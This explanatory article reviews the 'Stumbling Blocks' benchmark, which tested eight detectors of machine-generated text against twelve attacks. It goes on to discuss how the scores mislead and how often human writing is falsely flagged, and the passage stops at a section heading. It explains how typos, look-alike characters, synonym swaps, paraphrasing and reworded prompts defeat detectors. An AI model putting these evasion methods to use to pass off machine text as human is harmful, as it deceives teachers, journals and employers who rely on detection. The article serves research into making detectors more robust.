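# The "Stumbling Blocks" stress test of machine-generated text detectors

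## What was tested: the detectors, the texts and the attacker

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) lists academic integrity checks, content moderation and hiring among the high-stakes uses of detectors. Most detectors exploit the way language models write. The model, called the generator, builds a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates ranked by probability. The result tends to be more predictable than human prose. But anyone can edit the text afterward or change the request that produced it, and either may remove the statistical traces that detectors look for.

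*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of this tampering detectors can withstand. Its eight authors, from the University of Washington, Xi'an Jiaotong University, Johns Hopkins University and Peking University, posted a preprint in February 2024 and published the final paper that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Earlier studies had mostly looked at one detector or one kind of attack, where an attack is any change to the prompt, the generation or the finished text that may make machine text pass as human. *Stumbling Blocks* tests eight detectors against twelve attacks. Almost no detector withstood every attack, and performance fell by an average of 35% across all detectors and attacks.

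### Detectors that measure word probabilities

Four of the eight detectors are metric-based, which means they need no training and score a text by how probable its words are under a language model. The detector runs the text through the model and records the probability the model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. Generators mostly pick from their most probable words, and people choose less probable ones more often. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) found that human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 2.41 times as often as machine texts did.

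GLTR began as a visual aid that coloured each word by its rank in a language model's predictions. It raised students' accuracy at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%. The tool offered three tests, based on each word's probability, its rank, and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. In the stress test, "GLTR" refers only to the simplest of these, which labels a text machine-written if the average probability of its tokens is high. In the tool's original evaluation, this test did worse than a classifier that used the ranks, with an AUC (explained below) of 0.71 against 0.87.

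Rank and LogRank use each token's position in the model's list instead of its probability, and a low score on either suggests machine-generated text. If four tokens rank 1, 3, 1 and 200, their average rank is 51.25, almost entirely because of the last token. Moving that token to rank 2,000 raises the average to about 501. LogRank averages the logarithms of the ranks, so the same change raises its score only from 1.60 to 2.17. A single odd name or technical term therefore affects LogRank much less than Rank.

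DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, checks how a text's probability changes when its wording changes, not just whether that probability is high. It assumes that a generator's text sits near a local peak of the generator's own probability function, so a small rewording usually lowers the probability. Rewording a human text slightly may raise or lower it.

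1. Blank out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, and let a second model, T5, fill the gaps. Repeat this to get several slightly rewritten copies.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every copy under the scoring model.
3. Subtract the copies' average from the original's value.

In symbols, for a text x with rewritten copies x̃, the score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃).

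A large positive d suggests that a machine wrote the text, and a d near zero suggests that a person did. A normalised variant divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, this typically raised the AUC by about 0.02.

An average over one or two rewritten copies is noisy, and Mitchell and colleagues saw accuracy improve until they used about 100. The stress test used 1 or 10. Its paper lists the rewriting model as the small version of T5 in one place and the three-billion-parameter version in another. The example commands in the code that Wang and colleagues released use the larger one. The discrepancy matters because larger rewriting models gave better detection in the original DetectGPT experiments.

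### Detectors that learn from examples

Three more detectors are fine-tuned classifiers. Their makers took an existing language model and trained it on labelled examples to tell human texts from machine texts. Such a detector can pick up patterns of style that no one specified in advance, but what it learns depends heavily on the examples.

OpenAI built the oldest of the three detectors to recognise GPT-2 output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that analyses text rather than writing it, on GPT-2 output and human-written web pages from the WebText dataset. The detector recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was lower on short passages, rising above 90% only at roughly 100 tokens, which is close to the length of the texts in the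 stress test.

SimpleAI's detector also builds on RoBERTa, but its machine examples come from ChatGPT. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made it for *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, using 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers to 24,322 English questions. About 70% of the questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the rest covered finance, medicine and encyclopedic topics. None of this is news writing, so the detector's results on news articles test how well it transfers.

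Wang and colleagues trained the third classifier themselves, starting from a model called DeBERTa and using news texts from the same generator whose output it was later tested on. This gave it a considerable advantage. A teacher or an editor rarely knows which generator to prepare for, let alone has thousands of labelled samples of its output on the right subject.

The eighth detector uses a watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). The watermark biases the generator towards a changing, pseudo-random "green" part of the vocabulary, and the detector checks whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would explain.

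These eight methods fill eleven rows of the paper's leaderboard because DetectGPT appears in three settings (one rewrite, ten rewrites, and ten rewrites with normalisation) and OpenAI's detector in two sizes (125 million and 355 million parameters). Several of the methods are still used for comparison. The nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested in October 2026 include average log probability, LogRank and a RoBERTa classifier trained on the SimpleAI data.

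### The texts

The stress test builds its data using a method from *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The generator receives the first 20 tokens of a human-written news article and continues from there. Each human text therefore has a machine counterpart with the same opening and usually the same subject, so a detector cannot succeed just by relying on differences in subject. For example, one human article reports a poll on where Americans get their news, and the machine version opens with the same words but then gives its own survey figures, which look invented.

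The texts average about 110 tokens, which is no more than a long paragraph. Wang and colleagues chose this length partly because longer texts give a detector more evidence and could make the task too easy. They split the collection into 8,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with equal numbers of human and machine texts, so each test score is based on 500 human texts and 500 machine texts.

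"Stumbling Blocks" uses GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, as its default generator, and GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 as checks. GPT-J is an odd choice for a 2024 paper. The stated reason is that metric-based detectors already did poorly on stronger generators before any attack, so there was little further decline to measure.

Temperature controls how readily a generator picks less probable tokens. "Stumbling Blocks" used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-J, because GPT-J repeated itself at lower values. A high temperature makes text less predictable, and metric-based detectors rely on predictability, so the GPT-J texts were probably harder for them to detect than the same model's output at an ordinary setting.

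### The attacker

The attacker in these experiments does not know which detector is in use, how it works or what score it gives. The attacker can only write prompts for the generator and adjust sampling settings such as the temperature, which is roughly what a paying customer of a closed model could do in 2024. Two of the twelve attacks don't fully fit these limits because they alter the text while the generator is still writing it. "Stumbling Blocks" acknowledges that these attacks require a model whose inner workings are open to the attacker.

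"Stumbling Blocks" applies every attack only to the machine texts, at several strengths where possible. An attack's strength is called its budget, meaning how much it changes a text or lowers its quality. Shill and Nandi criticise leaving the human texts unchanged, because real human writing also passes through grammar checkers and formatting tools.

The limits on the attacker rule out adversarial attacks, in which someone tries many small changes against a particular detector and keeps those that lower its score. Wang and colleagues cite Shi and others (2023), who deceived OpenAI's detector, DetectGPT and a watermark in this way. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that publishing their detector would help people evade it. An attacker who can query the detector could therefore do more damage than the stress test records.

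The test favoured the metric-based detectors by giving them the generator itself as their scoring model. GPT-J, for example, scored its own text. In practice, someone checking a suspicious essay does not know which model to load, and could not load a closed model anyway. DetectGPT performed worse when Mitchell and colleagues used one model to score another's text.

Wang and colleagues also needed a stand-in for GPT-4 in the stress test, and they used the smallest GPT-2. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) had found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that small models recognise other models' text better than large ones do. A comparison of twelve candidates in the stress test also favoured the smallest GPT-2.

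### Measuring a detector

A detector returns a score, and someone must still decide how high a score counts as "machine". The paper mostly uses measures that do not depend on one fixed cut-off. Take ten invented texts, with a higher score meaning more machine-like:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 |
| Machine texts | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUC is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one. The example has 25 possible pairs of a machine text and a human text. The machine text at 0.40 scores above three human texts, those at 0.55 and 0.65 score above four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 score above all five. The machine text therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the detector tends to score human texts above machine ones. The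 paper multiplies AUC by 100, so 0.84 appears as 84.

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, is a more practical measure. Suppose a school accepts wrongly flagging one human text in five. A cut-off of 0.50 then flags one human text (0.70) and four of the five machine texts, a detection rate of 80%. If the school accepts no false positives, the cut-off must rise above 0.70 and the detection rate falls to 40%, although the scores and the AUC stay the same. Wang and colleagues report detection rates at false-positive rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

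Before any attack, the detectors reached these AUCs (a dash marks a combination for which the paper gives no unattacked figure):

| Detector | GPT-J | LLaMA-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 84.46 | 84.09 | 62.41 |
| Rank | 68.13 | 67.15 | 62.15 |
| LogRank | 87.36 | 87.25 | 65.96 |
| DetectGPT, 1 rewrite | 68.66 | 57.83 | 51.22 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites | 83.12 | 66.26 | 55.61 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites, normalised | 85.16 | 72.91 | 59.53 |
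| OpenAI, base | 83.12 | 74.40 | 55.72 |
| OpenAI, large | 88.55 | 79.62 | 57.70 |
| SimpleAI | 87.98 | 88.26 | 86.81 |
| DeBERTa | 91.90 | – | 100.0 |
| Watermark | 99.94 | – | – |

On GPT-J text, watermark detection is nearly perfect, and most of the other detectors score between 83 and 92. DetectGPT does worse than it did when Mitchell and colleagues tested it on GPT-J's continuations of news articles. They reported the equivalent of 97 for DetectGPT and 86 for LogRank. In the stress test, LogRank scores about the same as before, but DetectGPT reaches 85.16 at best, which is below LogRank. The stress test used a reduced version of DetectGPT, with 10 rewrites instead of 100, which probably explains much of the gap, though the articles and the temperature also differ.

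The GPT-4 column is harder to interpret. Most metric-based scores drop to the fifties or low sixties even without an attack, but the generator and the scoring model changed together, so their effects can't be separated. OpenAI's detector, which uses no scoring model, drops just as far, probably because it was trained on GPT-2 text. The score of SimpleAI's detector barely changes, perhaps because ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and write alike. Results from Pu and colleagues are consistent with that explanation. On GPT-4's news articles, a classifier trained on GPT-3 text scored less than four percentage points below one trained on GPT-4 itself, whereas a classifier trained on a mixture of models without GPT-3 or GPT-4 was only 42.7% accurate, below chance. All five generators in the stress test date from 2023 or earlier, so its starting scores are a poor guide to how the same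 detectors would perform on text from 2026 models.

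## What the twelve attacks did to detectors that use no watermark

Seven of the twelve attacks alter a finished text, so they need no access to the generator. Three alter the prompt, and two interfere with decoding, the step in which the generator picks each token.

| Attack | Stage | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | After generation | Characters | None |
| Look-alike letters | After generation | Characters | None |
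| Invisible and formatting characters | After generation | Characters | None |
| Synonym substitution | After generation | Words | None |
| Span rewriting | After generation | Phrases | None |
| Sentence rewriting | After generation | Single sentences | None |
| Passage rewriting | After generation | Whole text | None |
| Prompt rewording | Before generation | Prompt | Prompt |
| Examples in the prompt | Before generation | Prompt | Prompt |
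| Character-substituted generation | Before generation, reversed afterwards | Prompt, then letters | Prompt |
| Emojis during generation | During generation, removed afterwards | Sentence endings | Decoding |
| Typos during generation | During generation, reversed afterwards | Letters | Decoding |

Wang and colleagues report the damage as relative AUC, which is a detector's AUC under attack as a percentage of its AUC without attack. A value above 100 means the attack made machine text easier to detect. The value that corresponds to random guessing depends on the detector's AUC without attack, and is about 59 for GLTR, whose AUC was 84.46.

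### Editing attacks

The three editing attacks keep the wording but add typing errors, replace letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, or insert invisible characters and alter formatting such as line breaks. The typos imitate real keyboard errors: 55.6% are wrong letters, 23.0% missing letters, 20.3% extra letters and 1.1% swapped neighbours. The budget is measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Typing "thier" for "their" counts as two edits.

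Changing two to six characters, or 0.35% to 1.06% of a text, pushed most detectors below random guessing. At about 18 edits, relative AUC was 2.14 for GLTR, between 15 and 45 for the versions of DetectGPT, and 34.76 for OpenAI's large detector. GLTR's figure means an actual AUC of about 0.02, so it scored the human article as more machine-like than the machine's in nearly every pair. SimpleAI's detector instead rose to 111.6. DeBERTa did not decline overall either, averaging 104.1 across the editing attacks.

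GLTR is reliably wrong here because typos can make machine text look less probable than human text. In an invented example, a detector averages the log probabilities of a text's tokens, and a machine text of 110 tokens averages −3.0 while its human counterpart averages −3.3. The detector ranks the pair correctly. If four typos then lower four tokens from −3 to −12 each, the machine text's total falls from −330 to −366 and its average to −3.33, just below the human text's. Each additional typo of this kind would lower the average further.

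DetectGPT fails for a related reason. Its rewriting model may replace a misspelled word with a correct one, which makes the rewritten copy more probable than the original. The score d then turns negative and falls below that of an untouched human text. DetectGPT with one rewritten copy lost less performance than the versions with ten, which Wang and colleagues call counterintuitive. This is probably because a score based on a single copy is so noisy that the AUC stays close to 0.5 whether the detector is mostly right or mostly wrong.

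Wang and colleagues tested their explanation in two ways. They plotted GLTR and DetectGPT scores at increasing budgets, and the machine texts' scores first overlapped with the human ones and then moved past them. They also patched DetectGPT to find the least probable tokens in a text, stop the rewriting model from changing them, and leave them out of the probability calculation. With ten rewrites, typos had cut the AUC from 0.831 to 0.330, and the patch raised it to 0.605. The normalised version recovered from 0.274 to 0.603, and the version with one rewrite from 0.430 to 0.511. Because the patch targets the supposed cause, these gains are good evidence that improbable tokens cause much of the drop in AUC. The patch is a weak defence, since an AUC of 0.6 is of little use for checking a text.

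Discarding tokens also throws away evidence, because people choose improbable words too. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, studied a gentler remedy called clipping. It keeps every token but limits how strongly any one of them can count against machine authorship. If φ is a token's score, with higher values pointing to a machine, the clipped score is

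max(φ, a)

for some floor a. With a floor of −6 in the example above, the four typos would lower the machine text's total by 12 instead of 36. Its average would be −3.11, still above −3.3, although the floor might raise the human text's average as well.

In experiments that replaced 20% of a machine-generated text with human writing, clipping raised the average detection rate of all seven metric-based detectors at a 5% false-positive rate. The detection rate of Binoculars, a newer detector that compares two models' predictions, rose by 27 percentage points when the replacements were at random positions. Li and colleagues also tested clipping on RAID, a public collection of attacked texts. Rank's detection rate rose by 30 percentage points on texts with changed capitalization, but only when the clipping floor was tuned to that attack, and someone checking a text rarely knows which attack to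 tune for.

Clipping cannot protect a detector against unlimited editing. Li and colleagues proved a limit under a simplified model in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. If no token is ever more than twice as probable from the machine as from one particular human writer, an editor who controls half of the tokens can make the machine's output match that writer's exactly, and no detector can tell the two apart. Below that limit, a clipped test becomes reliable as texts grow longer, but this result gives little information about passages of 110 tokens.

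Look-alike letters and invisible characters are simpler to counter. Shill and Nandi removed or converted them before scoring the text and recovered most or all of the lost detection.

Wang and colleagues suspect that, among the fine-tuned detectors, OpenAI's failed under editing attacks because they were trained on outdated GPT-2 text, whereas SimpleAI's detector and DeBERTa were trained on text from newer generators. This explanation fits DeBERTa, which was trained on GPT-J news, better than SimpleAI's detector, which was not. Most of the human examples used to train SimpleAI's detector also came from Reddit, where typos are common, so one might expect typos to make a text look more human to it. Size may matter as well, since OpenAI's large detector averaged 57.77 across the editing attacks and the small one 36.63. In Shill and Nandi's tests, heavy character edits reduced the AUC of a RoBERTa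 classifier with the same training data as SimpleAI's detector from 0.72 to below 0.1, so the training data alone probably does not explain the robustness seen in 2024.

### Paraphrasing attacks

Four attacks reword a finished text and are meant to keep its meaning. Synonym substitution replaces single words with alternatives from a dictionary or from a language model that considers the context. Span rewriting replaces short stretches of text, using the same method DetectGPT uses to make its rewritten copies. Sentence rewriting uses a model called Pegasus on one sentence at a time. Passage rewriting uses Dipper, a model that can also merge, split and reorder sentences.

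BERTScore measures the budget here by using a language model to compare the meaning of the rewritten text with that of the original. A lower score means a larger budget. At equal BERTScore, swapping words harmed detectors more than rewriting sentences did. Synonym swaps drove the AUC of metric-based detectors towards zero. DetectGPT did slightly better than the others against these swaps, but not against larger-scale rewriting.

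Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how concentrated the damage is. A synonym that the generator would not have picked causes an abrupt drop in probability at one point, while a rewritten sentence spreads a milder drop over many tokens. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the result of the DetectGPT patch. In Shill and Nandi's later tests, synonyms likewise hurt every probability-based detector and barely affected trained classifiers.

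Among the fine-tuned detectors, SimpleAI's averaged a relative AUC of 97.51 across the paraphrasing attacks, and OpenAI's large detector averaged 97.84. However, the OpenAI detectors' scores dropped under synonym substitution and then recovered as more words changed. DeBERTa's scores showed the same pattern under passage rewriting. This suggests that paraphrasing doesn't simply make a text more human, since more paraphrasing should then make detection steadily harder.

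Wang and colleagues surmise that the paraphraser, itself a language model, leaves its own detectable patterns in the text. Light rewriting would blur the original generator's patterns and make detection harder, while heavy rewriting would replace them with the paraphraser's, which a detector may also recognise. The stress test contains no experiment that isolates this effect, but other work supports parts of the idea.

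Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained classifiers to identify which of seven authors, one human and six language models, had produced a text. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, a fine-tuned classifier's F1 score, which balances missed and false attributions, fell by 57.1% when the original author was counted as the correct answer, but by only 6.9% when ChatGPT was. When Dipper rewrote the texts, the errors were spread more evenly over the seven authors. This doesn't rule out a Dipper signature, because Dipper was not among the seven and the classifier could not name it.

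A more direct check is to run the paraphraser on human writing. When Shill and Nandi did this with Dipper, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased texts as machine-written, at a threshold that flagged 1% of the originals. Dipper evidently adds something that at least some detectors flag as machine writing.

Paraphrasing can also hide which model wrote a text without making the text indistinguishable from human writing. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), paraphrasing cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying which of seven models had written a passage from 98.7% to 53.1%. A separate classifier still distinguished the passages from human text with an AUC above 0.9999, though it was tested against only one collection of human writing. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark of paraphrasing attacks, provides similar evidence. Repeated paraphrasing moved texts further from human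 writing, while their distance from machine text stayed constant.

### Prompting attacks

The attacker can also leave the finished text alone and change the request. Prompt rewording passes the opening words of the article through Pegasus before the generator continues from them. A second attack shows the generator a human text as an example to follow and a machine text as an example to avoid. In character-substituted generation, the prompt asks the model to swap certain letters throughout its answer, and the attacker swaps them back afterwards. Wang and colleagues give each attack a single strength, because prompts are hard to vary by degrees. The relative AUCs, rounded to one decimal place, were:

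| Detector | Reworded prompt, GPT-J | Reworded prompt, GPT-4 | Examples in prompt, GPT-4 | Character substitution, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 105.3 | 111.3 | 96.8 | 16.4 |
| Rank | 103.8 | 114.5 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| LogRank | 105.0 | 111.7 | 97.4 | 16.6 |
| DetectGPT, 1 rewrite | 99.6 | 109.4 | 99.0 | 59.7 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites | 100.0 | 112.9 | 96.8 | 31.4 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites, normalised | 99.9 | 112.9 | 97.2 | 35.6 |
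| OpenAI, base | 115.9 | 135.8 | 96.7 | 54.0 |
| OpenAI, large | 110.4 | 128.1 | 99.8 | 57.3 |
| SimpleAI | 25.6 | 33.2 | 102.6 | 107.4 |
| DeBERTa | 43.7 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 108.1 |

Rewording the prompt did not hurt the metric-based detectors, presumably because the generator still produced words to which it assigned high probability. But SimpleAI's detector, which had withstood every attack described so far, fell to an actual AUC of about 0.23 on GPT-J text, and DeBERTa fell to about 0.40. The text did not get worse, as its MAUVE score, which measures how closely a set of machine texts resembles a set of human ones, rose slightly from 0.944 to 0.963.

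Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the kind of prompt used to generate the text, which they expect to hurt classifiers that generalise poorly. They do not test this explanation, and the results in the table fit it only partly. DeBERTa lost over half its score on GPT-J text but almost nothing on GPT-4 text. OpenAI's detectors, which were trained on the oldest material, scored higher after the rewording than before.

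Adding examples to the prompt brought GPT-4's texts closer to the human articles, raising MAUVE from 0.483 to 0.680, but no detector lost as much as 5% of its AUC. The metric-based detectors already had low AUCs on GPT-4 text. SimpleAI's detector started much higher and improved slightly.

Character-substituted generation produced the opposite pattern. The metric-based detectors' performance dropped sharply, OpenAI's detectors did much worse than chance, and SimpleAI's improved. The 108.1 for DeBERTa cannot be right, because Wang and colleagues list its unattacked AUC on GPT-4 text as 100, the maximum. Dividing the attacked AUC by DeBERTa's lower unattacked score on GPT-J text would produce such a figure.

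This attack also made the writing much worse. Perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model, went from 2.04 to 4.97 on the paper's scale, and MAUVE fell from 0.483 to 0.056. Wang and colleagues judged GPT-4 the only generator able to follow the instruction with acceptable quality, and even its output scored much worse on both measures. The rise in perplexity helps explain the detection scores, because metric-based detectors treat improbable text as human.

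### Attacks during generation

Wang and colleagues call the last two attacks "co-generating". One inserts an emoji after each sentence while the generator is still writing, and the other applies a fixed letter substitution to each token as soon as the generator picks it. The attacker removes the emojis or restores the letters at the end. Wang and colleagues measure the attack budget with MAUVE, where lower values mean more damage to the text.

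The attacker removes the emojis and inserted typos from the finished text, so stripping odd characters would not help the detector. But the generator produced each word from a context that contained them, which shifted its output away from what it would normally write. The detector then computes each word's probability from the cleaned context, which the generator never had. Both the shift and the changed context tend to make the words look less probable.

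Metric-based detectors did worse against this group of attacks than against any other. GLTR's relative AUC averaged 10.32, LogRank's 11.20 and Rank's 20.08, while the three versions of DetectGPT averaged between 43 and 66. The damage levelled off quickly as the disturbances grew stronger. DeBERTa averaged 64.28, its worst result in any group. OpenAI's large detector averaged 107.2 and SimpleAI's 95.04.

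These figures apply mainly to people who run an open model themselves, which fits poorly with the stress test's premise of limited access. Character-substituted generation is the closest equivalent through a prompt, but it lowers text quality much more.

Ordinary sampling settings can also hurt detection. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 configurations and found that changing a single setting could take detectors from near-perfect scores to complete failure.

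### Local disturbance and unfamiliar text

Metric-based detectors fail against local disturbances, whether typos, synonyms or letter swaps that the attacker later reverses. They perform much better against reworded prompts, which change what the generator writes about more than how it chooses words. Wang and colleagues tested the mechanism directly only for editing, but character-substituted generation raises perplexity, which is consistent with it.

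The evidence is weaker for the corresponding rule that fine-tuned detectors fail where a text departs from their training examples. DeBERTa was trained on news articles without inserted typos, yet typos did not hurt its performance. Wang and colleagues also give two different explanations of what such detectors rely on. For paraphrasing, they follow Liu and others (2022) in suggesting that detectors rely on long patterns, such as common phrases and sentence structures. For the attacks during generation, they suspect that DeBERTa relied on local features because it was trained on text from the same generator and on the same subject. But typos should also have hurt a detector that relies on local features.

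The base model is probably not the cause, since Wang and colleagues tried several in place of DeBERTa and saw the same overall trends. The training data is a likelier explanation. But the three classifiers' training sets differ in generator, subject and kind of human writing, and no experiment in the stress test varies one of these while holding the others fixed.

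## How to read the scores, and where they mislead

*Stumbling Blocks* summarizes its results in a leaderboard of relative AUC. Wang and colleagues averaged each detector's scores within each group of attacks, then took the unweighted mean of those group averages as its overall score.

| Detector | Average | Editing | Paraphrasing | Prompting | During generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 99.01 | 99.86 | 97.17 | – | 99.99 |
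| SimpleAI | 95.55 | 108.1 | 97.51 | 81.58 | 95.04 |
| OpenAI, large | 92.00 | 57.77 | 97.84 | 105.2 | 107.2 |
| DeBERTa | 87.24 | 104.1 | 81.49 | 99.09 | 64.28 |
| OpenAI, base | 83.71 | 36.63 | 91.46 | 104.4 | 102.4 |
| DetectGPT, 1 rewrite | 79.85 | 74.82 | 75.32 | 102.8 | 66.46 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites | 68.63 | 62.67 | 64.40 | 97.68 | 49.78 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites, normalised | 63.28 | 56.41 | 59.73 | 93.88 | 43.08 |
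| LogRank | 48.95 | 41.76 | 58.38 | 84.44 | 11.20 |
| Rank | 48.81 | 36.46 | 57.68 | 81.00 | 20.08 |
| GLTR | 48.18 | 38.82 | 55.80 | 87.79 | 10.32 |

The watermark ranks first because its signal is spread over many tokens, and most of these attacks leave enough of them intact for detection. The watermark's average score covers only three groups of attacks. Every trained classifier ranks below the watermark and above every metric-based detector.

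### Averages and worst cases

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 35% across all detectors and attacks, but the leaderboard scores give a smaller drop. The unweighted mean of the eleven rows is 74.1, a drop of about 26%. Counting each of the eight detectors once gives about 27%, and leaving out the watermark row gives 28%. The scores do match the paper's figures for smaller groups, which are drops of 51.35% for GLTR, Rank and LogRank together and 29.41% for DetectGPT. Wang and colleagues may have weighted the attacks differently for the 35% figure, but the paper does not explain the difference.

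An average score also measures how well a detector does against an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker would prefer whichever works best. SimpleAI's detector ranks second on the leaderboard, yet its AUC on GPT-J text fell to about 22.5 under prompt rewording. This failure is hard to see in the average because the detector scored high against typos and other edits. OpenAI's large detector ranks third even though it lost more than 40% of its AUC under editing.

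The attacker in the stress test does not know which detector is in use, so the worst case will not necessarily occur. But a school loses that protection if it announces its detector or always uses the same one.

### Weak detectors have little to lose

Relative AUC can make a detector look good even if it performed badly before the attack. On GPT-4 text, DetectGPT with ten rewrites has a relative AUC of 112.9% when the attacker rewords the prompt, but its actual AUC rose only from 55.61 to about 63. DetectGPT with one rewrite keeps 98.96% of its AUC when the prompt contains examples, but it started at 51.22 and was barely better than guessing before or after.

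A detector can also appear more robust than another because its AUC was lower before the attack. Under editing attacks, the three DetectGPT settings have relative AUCs of 74.82, 62.67 and 56.41. The version with one rewrite scores highest, but it also had the lowest unattacked AUC. Multiplying each figure by that setting's unattacked AUC on GPT-J text gives average AUCs of about 51, 52 and 48, all close to guessing. Wang and colleagues do tell readers to consider unattacked performance when choosing a detector.

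### From AUC to accusations

AUC takes in every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag half of all human writers. Anyone using a detector has to pick one cut-off, usually a strict one. These are the paper's detection rates on unattacked GPT-J text, in percent, for some of the detectors:

| Detector | AUC | 5% false positives | 10% false positives | 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
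| GLTR | 84.46 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 71.6 |
| LogRank | 87.36 | 50.0 | 65.6 | 78.2 |
| DetectGPT, 10 rewrites, normalised | 85.16 | 30.8 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| OpenAI, large | 88.55 | 53.6 | 65.6 | 78.0 |
| SimpleAI | 87.98 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| DeBERTa | 91.90 | 5.4 | 49.2 | 99.6 |

DeBERTa has the highest AUC in this table but caught only 5.4% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. So the 25 highest-scoring of the 500 human texts must have scored above roughly 95% of the machine texts. On GPT-4 text, however, DeBERTa caught 99.8% at the same false-positive rate.

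Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and the detectors perform as they did in the stress test at a 5% false positive rate. Each detector then wrongly flags 45 of the 900 human essays. SimpleAI's detector catches about 81 of the machine-written essays, so about 64% of its flags are right. DeBERTa catches about five, so only 11% of its flags are right.

Even if a detector caught all 100 machine-written essays, only 69% of its flags would be right, because the 45 false flags would remain. If just 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, about a quarter of SimpleAI's flags would be right. A successful attack lowers this share further, because it removes correct flags and leaves the false ones.

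*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, against 11 attacks. It compared them with each detector's cut-off set to flag 5% of human texts, but ZeroGPT, one of the commercial detectors, had a false-positive rate of at least 16.9% at every cut-off.

Commercial detectors often return labels instead of a score, so the person reading them has to choose the cut-off. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

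### When human texts change too

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shill and Nandi applied every alteration to the human texts as well as the machine texts. They drew 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. They used half of the human documents to set every cut-off so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, and the other half to measure the results.

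Inserting invisible characters produced the most extreme result. When only the machine texts contained them, the AUC for average log probability, which the 2024 paper calls GLTR, seemed to rise from 0.752 to 0.996 on RAID. Once the human texts contained them too, the AUC was 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the human texts. On DetectRL, log probability and LogRank flagged every altered human document. Across both collections, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack showed a higher AUC when only the machine texts changed, but none showed a significant gain when both kinds of text changed.

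A better detector did not protect human writers from false flags either. Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, separated unaltered human and machine texts better with the scoring models its developers recommend than with an older one. But with the recommended models, it flagged 99.9% of the RAID human texts that contained invisible characters, compared with 2% with the older model.

In the 2024 stress test, invisible characters made machine text look human to metric-based detectors, the opposite of their effect in RAID. The number of characters probably explains the difference. A few scattered ones are hard for a language model to predict, but RAID inserts so many that the model may start to predict the next one, which would make the whole text look predictable.

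The figures of 98% and 100% describe an extreme case, not the usual risk to someone who edits an essay, because few real essays are full of invisible characters. When Shill and Nandi misspelled words, used British spellings, removed articles, changed numbers or added extra spaces in the RAID human texts, no detector flagged more than 2% of them. These results partly support the view that ordinary editing is not an attack.

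The same results also qualify the 2024 finding on typos. Wang and colleagues pushed most detectors below chance with two to six character changes, but misspellings in the RAID machine texts lowered AUC by no more than about 0.03 for any of Shill and Nandi's nine detectors. RAID's texts are mostly much longer than 110 tokens, and its misspellings are common ones that a language model has probably seen before. A few random typos in a short passage are likely to hurt detection more.

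Writers who edit with a language model run a greater risk of being flagged. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the unedited abstracts from the earlier period.

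These flags are correct if a journal forbids all AI editing, but they are errors if it allows language polishing. The prompt also called for more than grammar correction. After Karr and colleagues ran the model's texts through a commercial tool built to evade detection, fewer than 4% were still flagged. A writer who openly uses permitted help could thus run a greater risk of being flagged than one who sets out to deceive, though the researchers did not check whether the tool preserved the meaning of the abstracts.

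### Cleaning the characters first

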